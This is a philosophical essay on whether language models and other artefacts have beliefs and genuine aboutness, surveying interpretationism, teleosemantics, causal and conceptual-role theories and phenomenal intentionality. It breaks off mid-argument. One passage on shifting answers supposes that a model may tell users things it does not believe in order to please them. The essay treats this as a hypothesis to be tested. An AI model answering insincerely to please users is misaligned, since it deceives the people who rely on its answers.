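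*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, its remarks might seem unconnected with its surroundings, since it could not say what the interrogator was wearing. Block's answer to this version of the objection is that if senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle prepare a robot's response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. The robot would still be using a table, though an even more absurdly large one.

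Language models are not such tables. Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store 10⁶⁰ conversations. No programmer thought of a model's puns in advance, although a few may have come from writers whose work was in its training data.

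That rules out only the extreme case. A more careful sceptic says that models do well on tasks close to their training examples but fail when the wording changes trivially. Millière and Buckner accept that this sometimes happens, and treat success on a task as evidence of competence that further findings can overturn. Tests with new materials can help, as can finding out how the network arrives at its answers.

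### The intentional stance

Dennett gives a different reason to think that behaviour settles what a system believes. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended, as people do with alarm clocks. From the *intentional stance*, one works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing a chess computer usually takes the intentional stance, because the quickest way to predict its next move is to look for a good one.

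Dennett holds the best-known form of interpretationism, on which anything whose behaviour is reliably predictable in this way, over a wide enough range, has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If Ava takes an umbrella, she may want to stay dry and believe it is raining, or want shade and believe it is sunny. A single action fits many such pairs, but a long record of her behaviour rules most of them out.

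On this account, Searle's dropped stone has no beliefs, because physics predicts its fall perfectly well and crediting it with a wish adds nothing. Crediting people with beliefs and wishes helps a great deal in predicting what they will do. Suppose Ava phones her husband to say that she is bringing her boss to dinner, and he asks her to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears can predict that two people and a bottle will soon arrive at the house. Dennett uses an example like this to argue that a being who could predict the motion of every particle, but knew nothing of beliefs, would miss a real pattern. The particles would move differently depending on Ava's route and where she bought the wine, but the overhearer's prediction would hold in each case.

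Block's machine is awkward for interpretationists. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict its answers from her beliefs and desires, so on their view it seems to qualify as a believer. Interpretationists can accept this, which few people will find credible, or they can require that the behaviour not come from a lookup table, in which case their view is no longer about behaviour alone.

### The vending machine and the survival robot

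Dennett also attacks the idea that people have a special, original kind of intentionality that artefacts lack. He begins with a soft-drink machine built to enter a state, Q, and release a drink when someone inserts an American quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, and we call that a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where customers pay with quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell from quarters. Q is now a mistake when an American quarter causes it but not when a quarter-balboa does, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q indicates depends on the job people have given the machine, and Dennett sees no deeper fact about what Q *really* means.

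Most defenders of original intentionality would agree with Dennett about vending machines. His second case is meant to extend the point to people. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule and build a robot to carry and protect it. Nobody will be there to steer the robot, so it has to find energy, recognise dangers, deal with other robots competing for the same resources, and change its plans when they fail. It may even come to pursue aims you would not have chosen.

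Dennett attacks the doctrine that the robot's states have only derived intentionality, however clever it becomes, because people built it to serve their purposes. Biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe living things as survival machines for their genes. If serving purposes other than its own makes the robot's intentionality derived, Dennett argues, then ours is derived too, from natural selection.

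The argument conflates two meanings of "derived". Ava's capacity for belief may derive from natural selection in the sense that selection explains why she has it. But her beliefs are not derived in the way a road sign's meaning is, because natural selection has no mind and does not read her thoughts or use them as signs. This defends original intentionality for people, but it gives no reason to deny it to the robot. If the owner died in the capsule and everyone else forgot about the robot, it would still steer away from cliffs because of states that register cliffs. Being built for a purpose is therefore not enough to make the content of its states derived. The vending machine is different, because without anyone to use it, it is hard to say why accepting a slug would be a mistake. None of this settles whether a history of selection can itself give states their content.

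### Whether interpretation needs an interpreter

Searle objects that only a thinker can take a stance. Anyone who interprets Ava must have thoughts about her. If those thoughts also need an interpreter, we get the same endless regress that Lerchner had to avoid. So some content must come from something other than interpretation. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who agrees with much of what Dennett says, remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have often been intemperate about Dennett's idea that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not.

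Dennett can avoid the regress by saying that Ava can have beliefs without anyone taking the stance towards her. She has them if her behaviour would be predictable from the stance, just as a sugar lump that never touches water is soluble because it would dissolve if it did. Her believing something is then a fact about her, and someone deciding whether to adopt the stance is only deciding whether to notice that fact.

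Searle can still reasonably object that interpretationists reverse the order of explanation. He would say that we can predict Ava's behaviour from her beliefs because she has them, while interpretationists say that she has them because the prediction works. Interpretationism also defines belief in terms of prediction, which is itself something believers do. We can therefore use it to identify which systems have beliefs, but it does not explain belief without relying on intentionality, which is what physicalists such as Dretske hoped to do.

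### Belief and desire in language models

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, the argument is that the models can answer questions and make suggestions, as users routinely say they do. If a model really answers a question about the weather in Oslo, it must have understood the question, and if it really suggests taking a coat, it presumably has some view about what would be good to do. Users can make these everyday observations without first settling how the network works or which theory of content is true.

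The argument depends on taking the everyday descriptions literally. The people outside Searle's room also call the symbols he hands back "answers", but he would say they are right only figuratively. Most people who say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold would take it back if pressed. Fewer would take back the claim that a language model answered their question, which gives the description some weight. Still, a critic who thinks answering requires understanding won't agree that the model literally answers until shown that it understands.

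Goldstein and Levinstein instead ask whether models meet the conditions that existing theories place on belief and desire. They conclude that models have inner states that represent the world. But beliefs and desires also guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

One worry is that a model which only produces text can't act in enough ways to have beliefs and desires. One reply is that a person who could act only by typing could still have them, and that some models control robot arms. Another reply draws on a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as proposer after playing the responder. Coding agents give better evidence. They divide a large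 task into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what an agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.

Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session may start without any memory of the last, and training may produce a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of aims. The first two are less serious than they look. An employee whose employer sets many of her goals still wants to reach them, and a person who cannot form lasting memories can still believe it is raining while looking out of the window. A patchwork of habits would matter more, because interpretationism requires a set of aims that makes sense of what a system does across many situations.

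### Shifting answers and role play

The same difficulty arises when small changes in a prompt produce very different answers. Murray Shanahan and others have stressed this sensitivity, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. If a model affirms something when asked one way and denies it when asked another, there may be no single belief to attribute to it. People's answers also vary with wording, so the question is how much a believer's answers can vary.

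Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another was writing yesterday. This is plausible if the agent in each conversation is consistent, but it does not explain answers that shift within a conversation. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers, with the model sometimes saying what it does not believe. This could be true, but it needs independent evidence, because if every inconsistency counts as a lie, no behaviour could count against the claim that the model has beliefs. The hypothesis would be better supported if it could predict *which* questions will get insincere answers.

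Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot's talk is best understood as role play. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits everything it said before. So the first answer did not report an object that the chatbot had in mind all along. A model that wrote down its choice in private notes before the questions started could avoid this. GPT-4.5 also played a role in the Turing tests, where it talked like an introverted young person, and nobody should have concluded that it believed it was one.

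Role play is a good reason not to take what a model says about itself at face value, but a much weaker reason to deny that it has any states with content. An actor who plays a man caught in the rain need not believe that it is raining, but he needs to know what rain is like and what people do in it. If a model plays roles in that sense, its performance depends on some understanding. If "role play" is only a figure of speech, it does not explain how the model produces lines that fit the part, and the explanation might or might not include states that are about rain.

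Interpretationists look for the attitudes that best explain all of a system's behaviour, including its pretences, so they don't have to believe everything it says. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to talk like someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and then to write a program that plans long-distance flights. If the agent keeps talking like a flat-earther but its program treats the Earth as a globe, the best interpretation is that it believes the Earth is round and is playing a part. If the program's geometry changed with every new persona, there would be much less reason to say that the agent had any belief of its own about the Earth's shape.

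## What gives a state its content

Unlike interpretationists, some philosophers have tried to say what makes Ava's belief a belief about rain without mentioning belief, meaning or anything else mental.

Dretske (1994), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, held that we understand a mind only if we know, at least in principle, how to build one from ingredients that are not already mental. Each theory of content is therefore also a claim about what an artefact would need in order to have content of its own.

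### Information

Dretske's first ingredient was information, which he also called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his definition was that a state of type R indicates that C is the case if, given certain background conditions k,

P(C | R, k) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, only visitors ring doorbells. This connection between ringing and visitors can be limited to the neighbourhood, but it must not be a coincidence. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

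Even a simple artefact such as a doorbell meets this condition. But a doorbell, like tree rings, cannot misrepresent anything, because if it rings when nobody is there, then by definition the ringing did not indicate a visitor.

### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Let F be the state of its visual system that triggers the tongue. Flies cause F, and on a simple causal theory that is why F is about flies. But if an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the pellet causes F too. The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly. On the simple theory, though, F is about whatever causes it, so it is about flies *or pellets*, and the frog has made no mistake. The same holds for anything else that causes F, so the theory implies that F can never be mistaken. This became known as the *disjunction problem*, after a 1984 paper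 by Jerry Fodor.

Probabilities do not solve it. Suppose that F occurs 100 times, 90 times because of a fly and ten times because of a pellet. Then

P(fly | F) = 0.9

P(fly or pellet | F) = 1

By Dretske's definition, F indicates "fly or pellet" but does not indicate flies. The result is the same if F is about whatever it makes most probable, since "A or B" is never less probable than A. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that a state often correlates best with something close to it in the causal chain. For example, his belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that he has been thinking about food than that there is any milk.

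Another idea is that a state's content depends only on what causes the state under good conditions. A fox might pass for a dog at dusk but not in daylight. Fodor replied that even if a state means *dog* in daylight, we still need to explain why it doesn't mean *dog or fox* at dusk. It is also hard to define good conditions without saying they are the ones in which the animal gets things right.

### Asymmetric dependence

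Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987, was that some causes of a state are more basic than others. Suppose that D is a state of Ava's brain that dogs usually cause and foxes sometimes cause at dusk. Following the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, D is about dogs if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. Anything else that causes D does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
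3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

Foxes cause D only because Ava takes them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing D, foxes would stop too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause D. So when a fox causes D, she has made a mistake. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food. Their salivation shows the same pattern of dependence, but it is not a thought about food.

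The theory has trouble with causes inside the skull, since a well-placed electrode could cause D even if dogs never had. It also has trouble with appearances. If dogs changed how they look, they might no longer cause D, but their old look still would. The look therefore seems to be the more basic cause, so by the theory D should be about the look rather than dogs.

A deeper problem is to explain why the link between foxes and D depends in this way on the link between dogs and D. The natural explanation is that D means *dog* and Ava mistakes foxes for dogs, but this assumes what D means, which the theory was supposed to explain.

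An artefact could meet Fodor's conditions whatever its history. It would need a state that dogs reliably caused and whose false alarms all depended on that connection. The second requirement can be hard to meet. If dogs and foxes trigger the same unit in a network because both have fur and pointed ears, neither connection depends on the other.

### Producers and consumers

*Teleosemantic* theories use functions like those of bodily organs to explain how a state can be wrong. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which it fails to perform. On the usual account, it has this function because past hearts were selected for pumping. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise did nothing to keep animals alive, so making it is not a function of the heart.

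Ruth Millikan published the best-known version in 1984. In her theory, a *producer* makes a representation and a *consumer* uses it to do its own job. Roughly:

*A state is about C if the presence of C explains how consumers guided by such states managed to perform their function in the past.*

Shea illustrates this with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees then fly in a direction and for a distance that correspond to the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. In the past, bees that responded to such a dance fed the hive because there was nectar at that spot. So the dance is about nectar at that spot, and it is false if there is none.

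The consumer in the frog is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. Snapping fed past frogs only when there was food where they snapped. F therefore means something like *frog food there*, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. F does not have to be reliable to have this meaning. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and a slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as diving for cover saved enough beavers when the danger was real.

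Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory in 1992 with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that red things cause. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means *no snorf here*, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state can represent something other than its cause, as when a tortoise recognises something as food although it can't see that the thing is nutritious.

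To meet Millikan's condition, an artefact would need a part that produced states, another part (the consumer) that acted on them, and a history in which acting on them had worked because C was present. Shea points out that consumers are hard to find in a brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between many areas. They may be just as hard to find in a large artificial network.

### Flies, food or small dark things

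Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle what F is about. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things feed the frog equally well. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, as the heart example shows. But in the frog's case, both properties played a causal role. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and snapping at them helped because those things were food.

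Karen Neander resolves this by looking at the system that produces a state instead of the one that consumes it. On her view, a state is about whatever its producer was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so they cannot have been selected for responding to nutritional value. F therefore means *something small, dark and moving*, and the kimu's brain state means *red*. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or even at its own limbs.

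Neander must also explain why F is about a thing in front of the frog and not about the light on its retina, since the visual system was selected to respond to both. She answers that it was selected to respond to the light *as a means* of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

The pellet makes F false according to Millikan but true according to Neander. Neander's reading fits vision science better, because researchers generally assume that a visual system represents a thing's visible features before any hidden ones. Millikan's better explains what the snapping is for. A machine that met Neander's condition would represent only what its sensors had been selected to respond to, while one that met Millikan's could represent things its sensors could not detect directly.

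### Shea's task functions

Shea keeps functions but does without consumers. He starts with what a system achieves as a whole. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

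An inner state gets its content from a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that helps explain how the system performs its task function.

In Shea's toy example, a robot moves along a line to a charging point. Register r tracks the robot's position, register t holds the charger's position, and the robot drives until the difference δ = t − r is zero. Suppose the charger is at 10 and a fault makes r read 2 too high. The robot will stop at position 8, where r = 10, and its battery will run down. It failed because r misrepresented its position. This explanation doesn't require a separate part that interprets r as a message.

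### Practical failure and falsity

All these theories connect error with functions, which concern practical success. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge objected that practical failure is not falsity, because whether a state is accurate is a separate question from whether it helps an animal survive. A rabbit that takes every shadow for a hawk is usually wrong, but it may live longer than a more accurate rabbit. A frog may be right that there is a fly in front of it and still die from eating it, because the fly carries a deadly parasite.

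Teleosemantic theories do not have to equate a state's truth with its benefit to the animal. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state F is false when there is no food where the frog snaps, whatever happens next. If a frog snapped at a pellet and caught a passing fly by luck, F would be false even though the frog got fed. The rabbit's alarm can still mean *hawk*, because freezing helped past rabbits when a hawk was present.

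Burge's objection is stronger as a doubt about where the standard of truth comes from. A heart also needs certain conditions to do its job, but a heart that pumps when there is no blood does not represent anything falsely. A teleosemanticist has to explain why the frog's snapping is different. The best answer is that F *stands in* for something, because the frog aims its tongue where F locates the prey and would aim it differently if F were different. This makes it useful to describe F as accurate or inaccurate, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks truth is more than a useful standard.

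### Why Dretske came to care about learning

Dretske looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" and thought he might have found it in certain marine bacteria that die in water with too much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the safer mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die.

This looks like a mistake about where the safe water is. But the magnets' function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. Giving the bacteria a light sensor would not help, because the function of the magnets and sensor together could then be to indicate either the magnetic field or dim light.

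In 1986 Dretske proposed that determinate content requires learning. Ava can learn any number of new signs of rain, such as a smell, a forecast or a neighbour's wet dog. Her belief cannot be about any fixed list of signs, since she can always add to the list, while the rain itself stays the same. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the signs anyone actually learns form a finite list. Dretske's proposal also implies that innate perception cannot misrepresent anything, which is hard to accept.

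By 1988 Dretske no longer thought learning was necessary for a state to have content, but he still thought it was necessary for that content to explain behaviour. Suppose an animal finds a peanut on its right whenever a light comes on, and so learns to reach to the right when it sees the light. An inner state that registers the light comes to control the animal's arm because the state indicates where the peanut will be. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why this particular animal is wired as it is. An innate reflex is different, because the success of the animal's ancestors produced the wiring.

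On Dretske's account, a state that carries information becomes belief-like when the system learns from the results of its actions, and this learning puts the state in control of an action because of the information it carries. The account doesn't require the system to be made of living tissue.

It is much less clear how selection could explain thoughts about quarks or tomorrow. Tomorrow has never caused anything, and quarks are everywhere, so no state could have been selected for responding to them in particular. David Papineau's theory, on which a desire is for whatever effect it was selected to produce, has a similar problem with novel desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, so that desire has no history of selection. Most defenders answer that simple concepts get their content from selection or learning, and that people combine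 them into new ones. An artefact with thoughts about the future would need a similar way to combine its states, and nobody has a complete account of how people do it.

### Maps and structure

A map of Oslo represents partly by its structure, because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Some philosophers think that inner states do the same. In the simplest version, a mapping *f* takes each inner state to a thing in the world, and a relation V among the states matches a relation H among the things:

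V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b))

For example, V could be one brain cell's tendency to activate another, and H could be the closeness of two places.

This condition is far too easy to meet. Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content* that "mappings are cheap". Four brain cells can be mapped one-to-one onto any four objects in 24 ways, and each mapping turns any relation among the cells into a matching relation among the objects. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Putnam's argument that a rock runs a program uses a similar trick.

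Limiting H to natural relations such as distance doesn't remove the difficulty. The paint tins on a shelf might happen to be in the same order as the stations on a railway line, but they are not about the railway. Pictures are also ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking up a hill, which looks just like a picture of a man walking backwards down it.

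The usual remedy is to require that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. If cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat uses these links to work out a route to food, then the match between cells and places helps explain how the rat reaches the food. Shea requires that the relation among the cells affect the system's later processing, and that the correspondence help explain how the system performs its task functions. The paint tins don't meet this requirement because nothing uses their order to navigate.

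An artefact would therefore need an inner pattern that its own processing depends on, and its success would have to depend on how well that pattern matches the world. It would not be enough that an observer could map the pattern onto the world. But if success means performing a task function, the question of whose functions count arises for this theory too.

### Roles in inference

Conceptual role theories hold that a state gets its content from the inferences that lead to it and from it. This works best for logical words. A symbol & means *and* if the system moves from "p & q" to p and to q, and from p and q together to "p & q". Causal theories have trouble with such words, because *and* is not a thing that could cause anything.

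The inferences that matter are harder to identify for a concept such as *rain*. If all of them matter, Ava changes what she means by "rain" when she learns that her umbrella leaks, because she now infers different things from rain. No two people would share a belief about rain, and hardly anyone would keep one for long. This is the problem of *holism*. The alternative is to count only a special set of inferences, but nearly everyone who has the concept would have to accept that set, and it would have to be detailed enough to distinguish rain from sleet. Shea reports that philosophers have had little success in finding such sets, except perhaps in logic.

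The second problem is that inferences alone do not determine what would make a belief true. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Neither Ava nor her counterpart there knows any chemistry, and they make exactly the same inferences about what they both call "water", but Ava's belief is about H₂O and her counterpart's is about XYZ. Some defenders add causal connections with the environment to the theory, or count perception and action as part of a state's role.

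An artefact could satisfy the purely internal version of this theory just by running the right program. That makes it the theory most favourable to strong AI, but also the one Searle's argument counts against most directly, since the rules in the Chinese room supply only relations among symbols. Adding perception and action brings the theory closer to the robot reply.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, turns its matter into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman would not mean anything by the sounds he made. Millikan's theory implies this too, because Swampman has no evolutionary history and his states were never selected for anything.

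Many people find this absurd. Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel or anything else, so it is not broken, though we might be tempted to say it is. If that intuition is wrong, our intuition about Swampman may be wrong too.

Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. XYZ is not water, even if no one can tell the difference, because water turned out to be H₂O. Similarly, if content turns out to depend on history, Swampman's states only look like beliefs. The analogy shows that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is not decisive, but it gives no reason to think that content does depend on history.

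Shea offers a better reason. We use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and when Swampman first appears, nothing makes one outcome a success for him and another a failure. This soon changes as he eats, learns and stays alive, since some of his behaviour then persists because of what it has achieved. A few days of individual history might be enough, so Shea thinks the example counts against theories that require millions of years of evolution.

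### Two identical networks

The same question arises for machines. Suppose that engineers train a network to recognise dogs in photographs, and a random-number generator independently produces a second network with the same wiring and weights. Even with only a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is 2^(−16,000,000), so nobody will ever come across such a pair. But the two networks would respond identically to every photograph, and a state D in one would have an exact counterpart in the other.

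Fodor's theory treats the two networks alike, provided that both have the same kind of camera, because it depends only on what would cause D now. Conceptual role theories also treat them alike. According to Millikan, Neander and the later Dretske, only the trained network could have content, because nothing selected or recruited the states of its twin. On their theories, no test of the networks as they are now could show which has content, so an investigator would need to know where the weights came from.

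Suppose both networks respond to a picture of a fox with D. We have a reason to call this an error in the trained network, because training corrected responses of that kind. In the twin, we could just as well say that D means *dog or fox*. Shea makes a similar point about a robot that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. The robot always drives to one spot until a random event resets its register, after which it always drives to another. If it had not yet recharged at the first spot, nothing determines whether it has gone wrong or acquired a new destination.

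This seems to be the best argument that content depends on history, because history supplies a standard for error that present structure may not. The history doesn't necessarily have to be long, since the twin could acquire a standard if feedback kept adjusting its weights. Running the twin with fixed weights would probably not be enough, because Shea counts a contribution to a system's own persistence only when the system is an organism, and a network whose weights no longer change doesn't learn from its mistakes.

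A more realistic case is a company copying trained weights onto a thousand computers, none of which has been through the training. Each computer still has its weights because those weights did well in training, much as a bee has its instincts because they helped earlier bees. On a historical theory, the copies therefore inherit the original weights' functions, whereas weights that matched them by accident would not.

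### Designed functions and trained ones

Most artefacts, like Dennett's vending machine, have functions only because people gave them a purpose. These functions cannot explain original content, because they depend on people's intentions, which already have content. For this reason, Shea leaves design out of his account of where original content comes from, though he allows that designed systems have task functions.

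Training differs, since the weights it leaves in a network are there because of their effects. This closely resembles learning from feedback, which Shea accepts as a source of underived functions. It is less like natural selection, because the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight instead of trying out rival networks. Neither Dretske's theory nor Shea's requires that kind of rivalry.

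Fodor's objection to learned functions applies here. Suppose that a teacher trains a pupil to produce D for dogs, but the pupil would also have produced D for a fox if one had appeared on the last day of lessons. We could then say that the pupil learned *dog or fox*. Ruling out foxes by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach *dog* makes the content depend on the teacher's mind. Similarly, engineers chose the goal and examples for a trained network, so any functions it has may really be the engineers'.

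The engineers' choices do not fully determine what a network learns to respond to, however. Suppose they want a network to recognise wolves, but every photograph of a wolf in the training set has snow in it, and the network learns to respond to snow. Training has stabilised a response to snow, so the trained function differs from the intended one. Similarly, a dog may learn to sit at a hand signal when its owner thought she was teaching it a word, even though she chose the rewards.

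On Shea's account, a function can be a system's own even if performing it does the system no good. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever does nothing for the rat's survival, but Shea counts it as a genuine, if marginal, task function. If the rat's function does not have to benefit the rat, a network's lack of concern for its own survival does not by itself disqualify the network's functions.

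So training could give a system functions that are its own in the sense that matters for original content. But it is still unclear what those functions are, which is the same problem the frog raised. The wolf detector's state means *snow* by Neander's criterion, because the detector learned to respond to snow. It may mean *wolf* by Millikan's, because responding to snow counted as a success only when there was a wolf in the picture. The training goal does not settle the question either, since, as Millière and Buckner warn, the objective that shaped a network does not completely describe what the network does. This also applies to language models, whose first training goal concerns only text.

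| Theory | A state is about C if | What an artefact would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information (early Dretske) | Given the state, C is certain; this allows no error, so it is only an ingredient of content | A reliable indicator, such as a doorbell |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | C causes the state, and all its other causes depend on that | False alarms that would stop if C no longer caused the state |
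| Consumer teleosemantics (Millikan) | The presence of C explains how users of the state succeeded in the past | Parts that produce and use the state, with a history of selection |
| Response functions (Neander) | The producer was selected to respond to C | Sensors or layers selected for their response to C |
| Learned indication (later Dretske) | The state came to control action because it indicated C | Learning from the results of its own actions |
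| Task functions (Shea) | A relation to C explains how the system performs its task | Robust outcomes that feedback has stabilised |
| Structural correspondence | The state's place in an inner structure matches C's place in the world, and the system exploits the match | Processing that depends on the structure and succeeds because of the match |
| Conceptual role | Its inferential role is the one that fixes C as its content | The right transitions between states, and probably links to the world |

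## Whether aboutness depends on consciousness

A system could have all the causal relations, functions and inferences that theories of content appeal to and still feel nothing. If those theories are right, its states could be about something, such as rain. Some philosophers think intentionality comes from experience, which these theories leave out.

Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. There is something it is like for Ava to hear the patter on her roof, and presumably nothing it is like to be her thermostat. *Phenomenal intentionality* is aboutness that a state has in virtue of such experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims:

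- *Weak*: some intentional states get their content from what it is like to be in them.
- *Moderate*: every intentional state either gets its content in this way or depends for it, at least partly, on states that do.
- *Strong*: every intentional state gets its content in this way.

Many philosophers accept the weak claim, which allows unconscious states to have content that owes nothing to experience. The moderate claim rules this out by making conscious experience the only source of original intentionality. Searle, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel defend versions of the moderate claim, and Angela Mendelovici defends the strong claim. All five reject the view that aboutness and experience are independent, which Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) describe in *Consciousness and Intentionality* as a widespread assumption of recent decades.

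### Searle's connection principle

Searle calls the way a state presents its object, as when Ava thinks of Venus as Hesperus and not as Phosphorus, its *aspectual shape*. In simplified form, his argument is:

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

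Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argues that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. He calls this the *connection principle*. Ava's belief that Paris is in France meets this condition even while she sleeps. The unconscious rules that linguists posit to explain how she forms sentences fail it if she could never become conscious of them. Searle wants cognitive scientists to replace such rules with descriptions of brain mechanisms and of what those mechanisms do for the organism, much as Darwin's followers stopped explaining plants and animals by purposes.

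The second premise needs more support than Searle gives it. A robot could keep two files on Venus, one for the evening star and one for the morning star, and update one without the other. The files would present the planet in two ways, and the robot would not obviously need to be conscious. Searle could reply that this is only as-if intentionality, but he would need a reason for saying so. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that he cannot think of anything other than consciousness that would distinguish real intentionality from the fake kind, and they ask why the difference shouldn't be relative humidity instead.

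They also find it unclear what "could become conscious" means. Suppose someone invented a pill that let people introspect the processes behind their speech. Linguists' theories might still be true, so a principle that requires only that such a pill be possible does not conflict with cognitive science. A stricter principle would say that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. But when Ava recalls a word that was on the tip of her tongue, the state's effects change so much that it may count as a different state. Similarly, Paul Revere's particular shout could not have been a whisper, even though a whisper could have had the same content.

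Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that *intentional zombies*, creatures that have intentional states but could never be conscious, are impossible. They set this claim aside because cognitive scientists study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But the claim matters for artificial systems, because a machine with content and no capacity for experience would be an intentional zombie.

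### Phenomenal duplicates

Horgan and Tienson (2002) try to show that experience is enough for content. They call two creatures *phenomenal duplicates* if their experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. Ava's duplicate might be a brain in a vat that a computer stimulates just as the world stimulates Ava's brain. When Ava sees a picture hanging crooked, the duplicate has an experience just like hers. That experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the duplicate, and there isn't one. The duplicate could even have the experience of checking the picture with a spirit level.

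The duplicate also shares Ava's feeling of accepting that the picture is there, and what it is like for her to wonder what to cook for dinner. Horgan and Tienson conclude that it shares many of her beliefs and other attitudes. They allow that some reference depends on the thinker's surroundings. If Ava thinks about Bill Clinton, the corresponding thought in the vat refers to nobody, because the brain has had no contact with him. But they hold that experience settles what kind of thing the thought purports to be about.

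If this is right, theories that trace all content to the outside world are wrong, since no picture has ever affected the brain in the vat. But people who deny that Swampman has beliefs may well deny that this brain has any. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, add that the argument depends on experience and content varying together in a way that Horgan and Tienson have not established. Bailey and Richards are especially doubtful about content that goes beyond perception.

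### The argument from indeterminacy

The most common argument that experience is the *only* source of content starts with a puzzle from Quine. Whenever Ava sees a rabbit, she also sees undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. So whatever causes her to think "rabbit" comes with rabbit parts too. Quine thought that even her counting one rabbit rather than many parts doesn't settle which she means, because we could reinterpret her counting words to fit.

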